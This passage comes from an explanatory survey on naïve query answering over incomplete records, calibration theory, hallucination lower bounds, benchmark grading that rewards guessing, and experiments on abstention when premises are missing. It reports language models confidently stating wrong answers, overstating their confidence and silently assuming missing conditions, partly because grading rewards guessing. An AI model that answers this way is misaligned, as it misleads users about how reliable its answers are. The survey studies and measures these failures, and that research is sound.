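The bound also works for a list of fixed length, such as a real clinic has. With one blank, two known codes and 12,000 equally likely ones, it is 2/12,000. The true figure for Ben is half that, because J45 would not make the answer wrong. With 100 blanks the bound rises to 43%, and with 200 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. It is this weak because it must cover every query, including those where any coincidence between two blanks matters, whereas a question about one patient depends only on that patient's blank.

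Liu and colleagues checked the condition for several common distributions. In a Zipf distribution, the r-th most common value has probability proportional to 1/rˢ, so a larger exponent s means more skew. Word frequencies and the numbers of links in social networks roughly follow this pattern.

| Distribution | Probability of the likeliest value | With k = 12,000 | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
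| Uniform over k values | 1/k | 0.00008 | yes |
| Zipf, exponent 0.5 | about 1/(2√k) | 0.005 | yes |
| Binomial (heads in k fair coin tosses) | about 0.8/√k | 0.007 | yes |
| Zipf, exponent 1 | about 1/(0.58 + ln k) | 0.10 | yes |
| Zipf, exponent 2 | tends to 0.61 | 0.61 | no |
| One value keeps half the probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |

Zipf distributions meet the condition if and only if the exponent is at most 1. Continuous quantities such as height also meet it if we divide a fixed range into ever finer steps.

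Meeting the condition gives little assurance by itself. At exponent 1, the most likely of 12,000 values still has a probability of 10%, and getting it down to 1% would take more than 10⁴³ values. Failing the condition is not always a problem either. If half of all blanks at the clinic stood for asthma, the condition would fail, but "Ben has no G10 diagnosis" would be an even safer guess. The safety of a particular answer depends on the probability of the values that would make it false.

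### Rules and missing rows

The law can also fail when more is known about a record. Guagliardo and Libkin give an example with three orders and two payments, one for order 1 and one for an order whose number is missing. Naïve evaluation lists orders 2 and 3 as unpaid, and both answers would be almost certain if the missing number could be any of infinitely many. But a payment has to be for an order that exists. If the missing number is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, orders 2 and 3 each have only a 2/3 probability of being unpaid. If the shop also never takes two payments for one order, the missing number must be 2 or 3. Each of those orders then has a 1/2 probability of being unpaid, and the list is certainly wrong because one of them has been paid.

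A foreign key is a rule that a value in one table must appear in another, and such rules are very common in databases. Libkin proved that under rules of this general kind, the probability of an answer still converges as k grows, but the limit can be any fraction between 0 and 1. Computing this limit can be #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the three-colourings of a graph.

The law still holds under some rules, including functional dependencies such as "each patient has only one diagnosis". If Ben has two rows with different marked nulls for his diagnosis, this rule means that both nulls stand for the same unknown value. Once we merge all nulls that must be equal and replace any null that must equal a known value, naïve evaluation again returns exactly the almost certain answers.

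The merging can reverse answers. Libkin describes a shop's records of what customers bought from two suppliers, with some products missing, and asks which products each customer bought only from the first supplier. Naïve evaluation returns two answers, and both are false if two of the unknown products are the same. If each customer buys only one product, those two products must be the same, so both answers go from almost certain to certainly false.

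Without that rule, one of the two answers is still better, because it fails only if the two products are the same, while the other also fails if an unknown customer turns out to be customer 1. The better answer holds in every world where the worse one does, and in some others, so we can rank these guesses without knowing any probabilities. But checking whether one answer is at least as good as another in this sense is coNP-complete in general, so ranking guesses is as hard as finding certain answers.

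All of this assumes a closed world. For an open world, Libkin gives a counterexample, an empty table with one column. Naïve evaluation returns "yes" to the query of whether the table is empty. But with k possible values, the complete table could contain any of 2ᵏ sets of rows, and only one of these is empty, so the probability that "yes" is correct tends to 0 as k grows. This calculation unrealistically treats all sets of rows as equally likely, so it doesn't show that a patient with an empty list of allergies probably has some. Still, the 0–1 law doesn't support answering "no" just because the table has no matching rows.

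### How often naïve answers lack a guarantee

Liu and colleagues also measured how often naïve evaluation returns answers that are not certain. They took four SQL queries with negation from the earlier study by Guagliardo and Libkin, modified them slightly, and added a fifth query for a graph database, which stores data as nodes and links. They ran the queries on small versions of two standard benchmarks after replacing 1% to 5% of the values with nulls.

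Guagliardo and Libkin's checking programs could miss some false positives, so Liu and colleagues used an exact method. For each naïve answer, they built the condition under which it holds, as in a conditional table, and used Z3, an SMT solver, to check whether any choice of values makes that condition false. If one does, the answer is a false positive; otherwise it is certain.

The table gives the share of naïve answers that were false positives and the average number of nulls that an answer's condition depended on, in a sample of 20 conditions per query.

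| Query | 1% nulls | 3% nulls | 5% nulls | Relevant nulls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SQL) | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 1 |
| 2 (SQL) | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 345 |
| 3 (SQL) | 0% | 0% | 0% | not sampled |
| 4 (SQL) | 0.4% | 1.4% | 2.5% | about 2 |
| 5 (graph) | 36.2% | 60.2% | 67.9% | about 5.6 |

The share of missing values is a poor predictor of the share of answers without a guarantee. With 1% nulls, the share of answers that were false positives ranged from 0% to 100% across the five queries. The number of relevant nulls explains much of this variation. In the unpaid orders example, a single payment with an unknown order number is enough to leave no order certainly unpaid. In query 2, any one of hundreds of unknown values could make an answer false.

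A false positive lacks a guarantee but may still be true. All 165 answers to query 2 were false positives, but this result alone does not show whether they were good guesses.

### How many possible values are enough

Liu and colleagues computed the probability of sampled answers for different numbers of possible values. To compare queries, they divided the number of values by the number of relevant nulls. They counted an answer as highly reliable once its probability reached 0.8. They tried uniform, normal, exponential and Zipf distributions. For the last three, they assigned the probabilities to values either at random or adversarially, to make the answer as unlikely as possible.

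With uniform and normal distributions, and with random assignment for the other two, the probability passed 0.8 by about 20 possible values per relevant null. The worst case, query 2 with an adversarial Zipf distribution, needed about 1,735 values per relevant null, compared with 4.5 for the uniform distribution. With 345 relevant nulls, that is roughly 600,000 possible values instead of 1,550.

A simple calculation reproduces both figures. Suppose each of the 345 nulls makes the answer false if it takes one particular value, which has probability p. The answer is then true with probability (1 − p)³⁴⁵. In the uniform case, p is 1/k, and this probability reaches 0.8 when k is about 1,550. The Zipf distribution in the experiment had an exponent of 0.5. If an adversary makes the harmful value the most likely one, p is about 1/(2√k), and k has to be about 600,000 to reach 0.8.

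That exponent is mild. At exponent 1, which still satisfies the theorem, the number of values given by the same calculation has more than 670 digits, so the law holds but has no practical use.

The threshold of 0.8 is also low, because it allows one answer in five to be false, which would make a control group unusable. To reach 0.99 in the uniform case, query 2 would need about 34,000 possible values, or 100 times the number of relevant nulls.

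Liu and colleagues relate the ratio of 20 to a record with about 5% of its values missing, which they call very common. They conclude that naïve answers are then highly reliable. This is too optimistic as a general rule, because the ratio depends on how many values a null could take, and a column with few missing entries can also have few possible values. If a yes-or-no field is blank for 1% of patients, each blank still has only two possible values.

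### Gaps that depend on one another

The theorem and the convergence results assume that nulls are independent, and Liu and colleagues leave dependent ones to future work. Suppose Ben's sister Dora is also a patient with a blank code, and each has a 1 in 12,000 chance of having G10. If the two nulls were independent, the chance that both have it would be 1 in 144 million. But Huntington's disease runs in families, and if one of them has it, the other's chance is about one half. The chance for both is then about 1 in 24,000, which is 6,000 times higher.

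Whether a value is left blank can also depend on the value itself. *Databases with Missing Values that are Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* calls this self-censorship, as when people do not report very high salaries. Its method computes the probability of each possible value given the rest of the row and the fact that the value is missing. In the earlier example of patients who ask for privacy, suppose that one patient in a thousand has G10, and that half of those patients ask for a blank code, compared with one in a hundred of the others. Among 100,000 patients, 50 blanks would stand for G10 and 999 would not, so nearly 5% of the blanks would be G10, almost 50 times the rate among all patients.

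These more realistic probabilities are hard to compute. In *Database Querying under Missing Values Governed by Missingness Mechanisms*, Bertossi, Toumani and Buron (2026) proved that answering queries this way is #P-hard even for queries that only select, join and project. Naïve evaluation finds the certain answers to those queries quickly, so finding the guaranteed answers can be easier than computing how likely the others are. They also offer an alternative that needs less computation. It answers the query only in the worlds that best fit the assumed mechanism, and a set of such worlds can be found in polynomial time. Both methods still treat separate rows as independent, so they would not connect Ben's blank with Dora's. Someone must also supply the mechanism, which may be impossible to infer from the record alone.

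We can use a likely answer in place of a guaranteed one if we know which values would make it false, can bound their probability given everything else we know about the case, and can accept the resulting number of errors. A long list of possible values is not enough, because other information can make one of them much more likely. In Ben's case, a line elsewhere in his file about a parent raises the chance of error from 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 2.

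Neither Libkin nor Liu and colleagues tested a language model. A model that outputs "Ben and Cal" gives the same answer as naïve evaluation, but the 0–1 law does not show how the model reached that answer, or whether it would leave Ben out if given information about his parent.

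## Theory and measurements of calibration in models answering from memory

A language model can also answer without being given a record, using its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can state from its trained weights. The training data is then the incomplete record, and the model cannot consult it. If the training data never gives a person's birthday, 365 dates are possible and none is a certain answer, so a model that names one has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Much of the research on such answers is therefore about calibration.

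### Calibration and certainty

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p, a fraction p of the claims to which it assigns probability p are true. In the standard example of a weather forecaster, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain. Calibration doesn't take much skill, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated.

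Calibration is a property of a set of claims, some of which can be false. Of 100 claims that a calibrated model holds with 95% confidence, about five are false, and the confidence level doesn't show which five. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims. If a short biography makes twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For the whole biography to have a 95% chance of being right, each claim would need to be about 99.7% likely to be true.

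If twenty claims each have a 95% probability of being true, then without assuming they are independent, the chance that all twenty are true could be anything from 0 to 95%. In a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" has a 95% probability for every ticket, but the twenty claims are never all true. Certain answers hold in every possible world, so if each of twenty answers is certain, all twenty together are certain too.

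### A lower bound from facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must produce plausible false statements, or hallucinations, at a certain rate, even if everything in its training data is true.

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives another example, the publication date of *The Shining*. Sums are not arbitrary facts, because a model can learn the rule for arithmetic and apply it to sums it has never seen.

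The theorem assumes that a model learns from n documents drawn independently from a fixed source, each containing at most one arbitrary fact. The model then writes documents without a prompt, and its hallucination rate is the probability that such a document makes a false claim.

Calibration here concerns how often the model writes a claim, not the confidence it expresses. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the claims it writes with probability z appear in the source's documents with probability z on average. A model that writes every conceivable claim equally often is calibrated in this sense, although nearly everything it writes is false.

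Suppose the training data consists of 1,000 lunch reports, 500 of which appear exactly once. If we set one report aside at random, the chance that it has no copy among the other 999 is 500 in 1,000. The next report from the same source would be compared with 1,000 reports instead of 999, so the chance that it is new is also about one half. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

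So about half of all future reports will be about lunches that the training data doesn't mention. To be calibrated, the model must also write about such lunches roughly half the time. But it can't tell from the training data which of them are true, and vastly more are false, so nearly all the new lunches it reports will be false.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound makes this precise. With probability at least 99%,

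hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true claims ÷ false claims) − 7/√n

For a perfectly calibrated model with a million training documents, half of them stating facts that appear only once, and a million false claims for every true one, the lower bound on the hallucination rate is 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.49. In general, no proof could give a much higher bound, because a nearly calibrated model can have a hallucination rate that never exceeds the share of facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala describe such a model, which repeats training facts most of the time and otherwise picks unseen claims at random.

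The proof also assumes that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, or at least that none is much more likely than average. This assumption fails for somebody who eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. Liu and colleagues' condition on nulls is similar, and fails for the same reason when there is a strong clue.

A second part of the assumption concerns how often unseen claims come up in the source's documents. Without it, the third term must be multiplied by n, and, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, the bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus. *Innovation* also distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the conclusion that it does so at about the Good–Turing rate. A user would need the second to judge how much to worry.

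The bound does not explain some of the best-known errors. Most published books and articles are mentioned many times, so there is no statistical reason for models to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. They also see no clear statistical reason for errors about a document in the prompt, since the model can check the text. Misreading the clinic's table would be an error of this kind.

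Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because the inequality allows a less calibrated model to hallucinate less. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), a study of the bound in a controlled setting, notes that the last two terms are negligible for realistic amounts of data, which leaves the share of facts seen once and the miscalibration. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, on a large body of text, and less so after reinforcement learning. That test measured the calibration of the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, which differs from the calibration in the theorem.

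### From recognising true statements to writing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". They argue that writing only true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so anything that makes true statements hard to recognise also causes errors in what models write.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are picked at random from all E plausible false ones. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we label a statement valid whenever the model's probability of writing it is above 1/E. Then

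error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The term δ compares two probabilities, that the model writes a statement above the threshold and that the source does, and is the difference between them.

The proof is short. Twice the error rate in labelling is the sum of two parts:

- The share of false statements that the classifier accepts. The model writes each of these with a probability above 1/E, so this share is at most the probability that it writes one of them.
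- The probability that a true statement from the source falls below the threshold. This differs by at most δ from the probability that the model writes something below the threshold. Such a statement is either false, or one of at most V valid ones, which the model writes with a total probability of at most V/E.

The false statements in the two parts are different, so together they contribute at most the model's error rate.

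A base model should have a small δ. If it wrote statements above the threshold too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a constant would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that adjustment.

A model can't reliably label a birthday as right or wrong when the date isn't in its training data, and each person has 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ from this bound, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is still 19% with a billion examples, but only about 8% with a million.

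Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The same model often miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but that error has a different cause, because the count can be worked out from the question. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, counted correctly, but reasoning can't produce a birthday that isn't in the training data.

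### Grading that rewards guessing

The bound applies to base models, but developers train their models further before release. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives this training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give "I don't know" a lower score than an answer containing false statements.

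The mathematics here is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say. The claim that developers' efforts to do well on such benchmarks cause the guessing does need evidence, and they did not test it by changing the grading and measuring how a model responded. The argument is plausible, since the incentive clearly exists, but the survey of benchmarks doesn't show how much of the problem the incentive explains.

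Their proposed remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. So answering pays only above the target. Suppose, as before, that Ben's blank code is equally likely to be any of 12,000, so that "Ben has no G10 diagnosis" has a probability of about 0.99992:

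| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Does answering about Ben pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| 0.75 | 3 | yes |
| 0.9 | 9 | yes |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | yes |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | no |

Requiring certain answers is the limit of this rule as t approaches 1. If a record has finitely many possible worlds and the least likely has probability q > 0, an answer that fails in at least one world has probability at most 1 − q of being correct. Once t exceeds 1 − q, only certain answers are worth giving. In Ben's case, this happens when the penalty for a mistake exceeds 11,999 points. With infinitely many worlds, there may be no such threshold. An answer can even have probability 1 and still fail in some world, as with Libkin's almost certain answers.

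The rule also requires accurate probabilities, and probabilities near 1 are hard to check. Even 30,000 independent answers without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, only that a model's error rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Such tests cannot establish that an answer is certain. Establishing that requires an argument about the possible worlds.

Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks, not just specialised tests, to use such confidence targets. If the instructions state the target t, a single model can be best at every target by answering when its confidence is above t and abstaining otherwise. They call this behavioural calibration. Anyone can check it by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at different targets, without asking it for a probability.

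### What abstention can and cannot avoid

A model that may abstain can avoid errors altogether. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This model is consistent with the bound because it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Its outputs differ greatly from the training text, so δ is large.

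In the everyday sense, though, this model is perfectly calibrated, since it is right every time it answers. A model has to write falsehoods to imitate a source that keeps mentioning new arbitrary facts, but the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easily misread as saying that it has to write them to report its confidence accurately.

A model that abstains may leave many questions unanswered, and in some domains this is unavoidable. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers systems that always finish and answer every question with yes, no or "abstain". He shows that for a theory such as arithmetic with addition and multiplication, no such computable system can avoid all errors and also answer yes or no for every statement that the axioms prove or refute.

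As Imamura says, the underlying result is from classical logic, and it follows from a standard argument. For any such program P, logicians can construct a statement G about numbers that is true exactly when P does not answer yes to G. The axioms can prove the outcome of any finished computation, so if P answers yes, they refute G, and P is wrong. If P answers no, they prove G, and P is wrong again. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on G, and then the axioms prove G. A programmer could add G to the program as a special case, but the same argument would produce another such statement for the new program.

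This result does not apply to a program that may run forever. Such a program can search for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and will eventually find one if either exists. If neither exists, it never stops, so a user who is still waiting cannot tell whether an answer will come. The result also does not apply to some weaker theories, such as arithmetic with addition only, because a program can decide every question in them.

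Imamura's result is similar to the earlier one about open-world records. It doesn't affect closed-world records like the clinic's, or birthdays, which a table can store. It describes the worst case and gives no error rate for any actual model.

### Wrong answers from recent models

In November 2025, Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced the Omniscience benchmark in *AA-Omniscience*. It measures how often models answer wrongly when they could abstain. The first version has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with t set to 0.5.

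Models have improved a great deal on AA-Omniscience in a year. In the original paper, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with 44. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the revised ranking, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

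The scores hide very different habits. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Since its net score was 46, it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Carbon this was 11%, which together with its net score implies that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong. From these shares we can work out how the two models' answers would have scored at other targets:

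| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Abstained or answered only in part | about 10% | about 37% |
| Score at t = 0 | 68 | about 59 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | 46 | 54 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | about 2 | about 45 |
| Score at t = 0.9 | about −130 | about 18 |

Fable 5.1 is better for a user who can easily check every answer, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for one who cannot. The lower rows may understate how well Fable 5.1 would do, because a model might abstain more if it were told about a heavier penalty. Fable 5.1's wrong answers also don't prove that it is badly calibrated. At t = 0.5, a model should answer even when it is only 51% confident, and about three quarters of Fable 5.1's answers were right.

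The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to give the right one. Fable 5.1's rate of about 69% therefore does not mean that 69% of its answers were false. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that ranked far from the top for right answers. Judging a database method by soundness alone has the same weakness.

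Knowing more facts and abstaining at the right time are therefore separate abilities. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Claude Fable 5, reports that the model ranked first for right answers and 15th for avoiding wrong ones. A developer can also move a model along this trade-off between versions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes its pre-release tests, reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right and more wrong answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

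The hallucination rates that companies report for their own models can change. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the model's reported rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Hallucination rates also depend on how hard the questions are, so the 2% cannot be compared with the Omniscience results.

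### How well stated confidence matches the facts

Omniscience records whether a model answers, but not how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on each of 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some questions tested recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. Others could be answered only by someone who had been present, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. The rest were about mathematics and the movement of objects.

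The evaluation used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing with a 25% chance of being right, and stating 25% each time, gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score among the models, 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367.

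The Brier score depends on both calibration and knowledge. A model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its score is 0.25, worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. A score worse than the random guesser's is therefore proof of poor calibration only if it is above 0.25, the highest score a perfectly calibrated model can get. Flash-Lite's score is well above 0.25.

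On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, as they should if they had no information, but they were right considerably more often than that. For a user who wants to avoid false answers, this underconfidence is safer than overconfidence.

Other tests found overconfidence in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined agents that answer questions from evidence, so it tests stated confidence but not memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence was about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. If twenty such answers were independent, the chance that all were right would be 67% at the stated confidence but about 2% at the actual accuracy. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence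 was buried. But in the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer that it was unsure of.

Training can greatly reduce such overconfidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to state its confidence. Across five sets of factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.357 to 0.036. Rescaling the original model's confidence reduced the gap only to about 0.17, and asking the model whether its answer was true barely helped. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that a model's overconfidence depends on what its training rewards. The trained model also had the highest accuracy of the methods compared, but at 27.4% it was still wrong on most questions.

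## Experiments with questions the given record does not settle

To test whether a model separates certain answers from plausible guesses, an experimenter has to know exactly what information the model had. This is difficult when the model answers from memory, because nobody can easily check which facts its training data contained. Experimenters usually take a solvable problem, remove a premise needed to solve it, and check whether the model responds that the answer is undetermined.

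### Removing a premise

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses a problem about the cost of a 36-minute call from a payphone. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem omits the rate for the first sixteen. If that rate is x dollars a minute, the call costs 16x + 4 dollars. The total is $8 at 25 cents a minute and $12 at 50 cents. Both are possible worlds, so no single amount is a certain answer. It is still certain that the starting rate was above 20 cents, since the rate drops to that amount, and therefore that the call costs more than $7.20.

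Removing a premise from a problem is a more direct test than factual recall because the whole record is in the prompt. The original problem also serves as a control, because if a model can solve it, poor arithmetic can't explain a confident answer when the premise is missing.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared gaps in a model's knowledge with missing context in the question. They prepared 539 questions with one right answer each, then made a vague version of each by removing details that identify its subject. Three open-weight models answered 65% to 69% of the original questions correctly. Given the vague versions, they overwhelmingly picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. Many methods of estimating a model's uncertainty worked well when the model lacked knowledge, but became worse or misleading when the question was vague.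 Good calibration on factual questions therefore doesn't show that a model can detect a missing premise.

The answer has to depend on the removed premise. If the rest of the problem implies that premise, the answer is still certain and abstaining is a mistake. The premise also can't be an entry in a complete list, because its absence can then justify the answer "no". The test needs answerable questions too, or a model that always abstains will get full marks.

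### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on *AbstentionBench*, their collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

Only some of the datasets test for missing premises. Others contain questions that rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion, or have no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues adapted three maths and science datasets by deleting everything before the final question in a problem. This is cruder than removing one premise, since a question such as "How many apples does she have left?" is obviously incomplete.

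A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Caveats and partial answers counted as abstentions, as did "I don't know". The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to isolate the effect of training for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in maths and science, the subjects they had trained on. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training bias models towards definite answers, which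 fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading.

Two pairs of models from early 2025 are weak evidence for a general rule, but later work found a similar pattern. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models from six families. Half of the test questions came from AbstentionBench and half from a set of school maths problems, some of which lacked one variable. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering. The reverse was true of the ordinary versions, although that result came from only four of the six pairs.

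Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed the answers of 83 who passed an attention check. Every reasoning model abstained less reliably than these people. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write their own replies. However, the models' prompt included a warning that information might be missing.

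Reasoning training doesn't have to have this effect, and its effect on abstention depends at least partly on what it rewards. In the same paper, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models, rewarding correct answers and correct abstentions and penalizing the models for continuing to reason after establishing whether information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models could still answer the answerable questions.

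### Choosing one possible world

A model that answers an undetermined question has to get the missing premise from outside the record. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RealFin* with 2,020 exam-style finance questions in English and Chinese. Of these, 1,178 were complete. Annotators made the other 842 from complete questions by removing conditions such as the outlook for interest rates, the valuation method or the accounting standard.

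The questions were multiple-choice, and even those with a missing condition had a reference answer. Another version of those questions replaced the reference answer with "none of the above". The table gives the percentage of English questions that each of five general-purpose models answered correctly.

| Model | Complete question | Condition removed | Condition removed, "none of the above" correct |
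|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.6 | 89.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8 | 89.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.4 | 88.8 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.6 | 86.3 | 56.9 |

All five models scored higher when a condition was missing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models silently filled the gap with a common scenario from their training data, which often happened to match the reference answer. The higher scores don't show that the models detected the gap, because the questions in the middle column offered no way to abstain. When "none of the above" replaced the reference answer, the average score fell from 88% to 66%.

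They relate this behaviour to default logic, published in 1980 by Reiter, who also named the closed-world assumption. A default rule lets us draw a conclusion that normally holds, as long as nothing we know contradicts it. For example, we may assume that a bird can fly until we learn that it is a penguin.

In terms of possible worlds, the model chooses one world and gives the answer that holds there. In one of the original questions, a bond's yield will fall by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The revised question is how far the yield will fall, with 10, 20, 25 and 30 as options. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and gave a confidence of 85. When "none of the above" replaced 25, its response was, "I can't answer this question. 20 seems the right answer."

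As this example shows, a revised question can differ from the original by more than a missing sentence, so the first two columns of the table are not strictly comparable. The last column doesn't reliably show whether a model noticed that something was missing, because a model that assumes 25 and can't find it among the options will also choose "none of the above".

Dai and colleagues therefore checked whether the explanations of some open-weight models named the missing condition. XuanYuan3-70B, a finance model, chose "none of the above" on 84.7% of the English questions but identified the missing condition on only 8.4%. Fin-R1-7B, a finance model trained to reason, did so on 42.5%, with almost the same share of correct choices. (For three other reasoning models, the reported scores with and without "none of the above" are identical to two decimal places in both languages. This is unlikely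 for separate runs, so those scores are poor evidence about the effect of the option.)

### Abstention caused by the prompt

A model can also choose an option such as "unknown" when the record does settle the question. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logical puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and a conclusion that those facts prove either true or false, so the answer is the same in every possible world.

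The models averaged 79.4% accuracy when they could answer only "True" or "False". When the prompt also offered "Unknown", they chose it for 34.5% of the puzzles, and accuracy fell to 59.5%. Offering an irrelevant word instead of "Unknown", such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One reply read, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." On ordinary questions with four options, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

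Ling and colleagues then reran the puzzles on which the models had abstained, this time without the option to abstain. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model can solve a share s of these puzzles and guesses at random on the rest, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.66, so s is 0.32. By this estimate, the models could have solved about a third of the puzzles on which they abstained. The other two thirds are consistent with real uncertainty.

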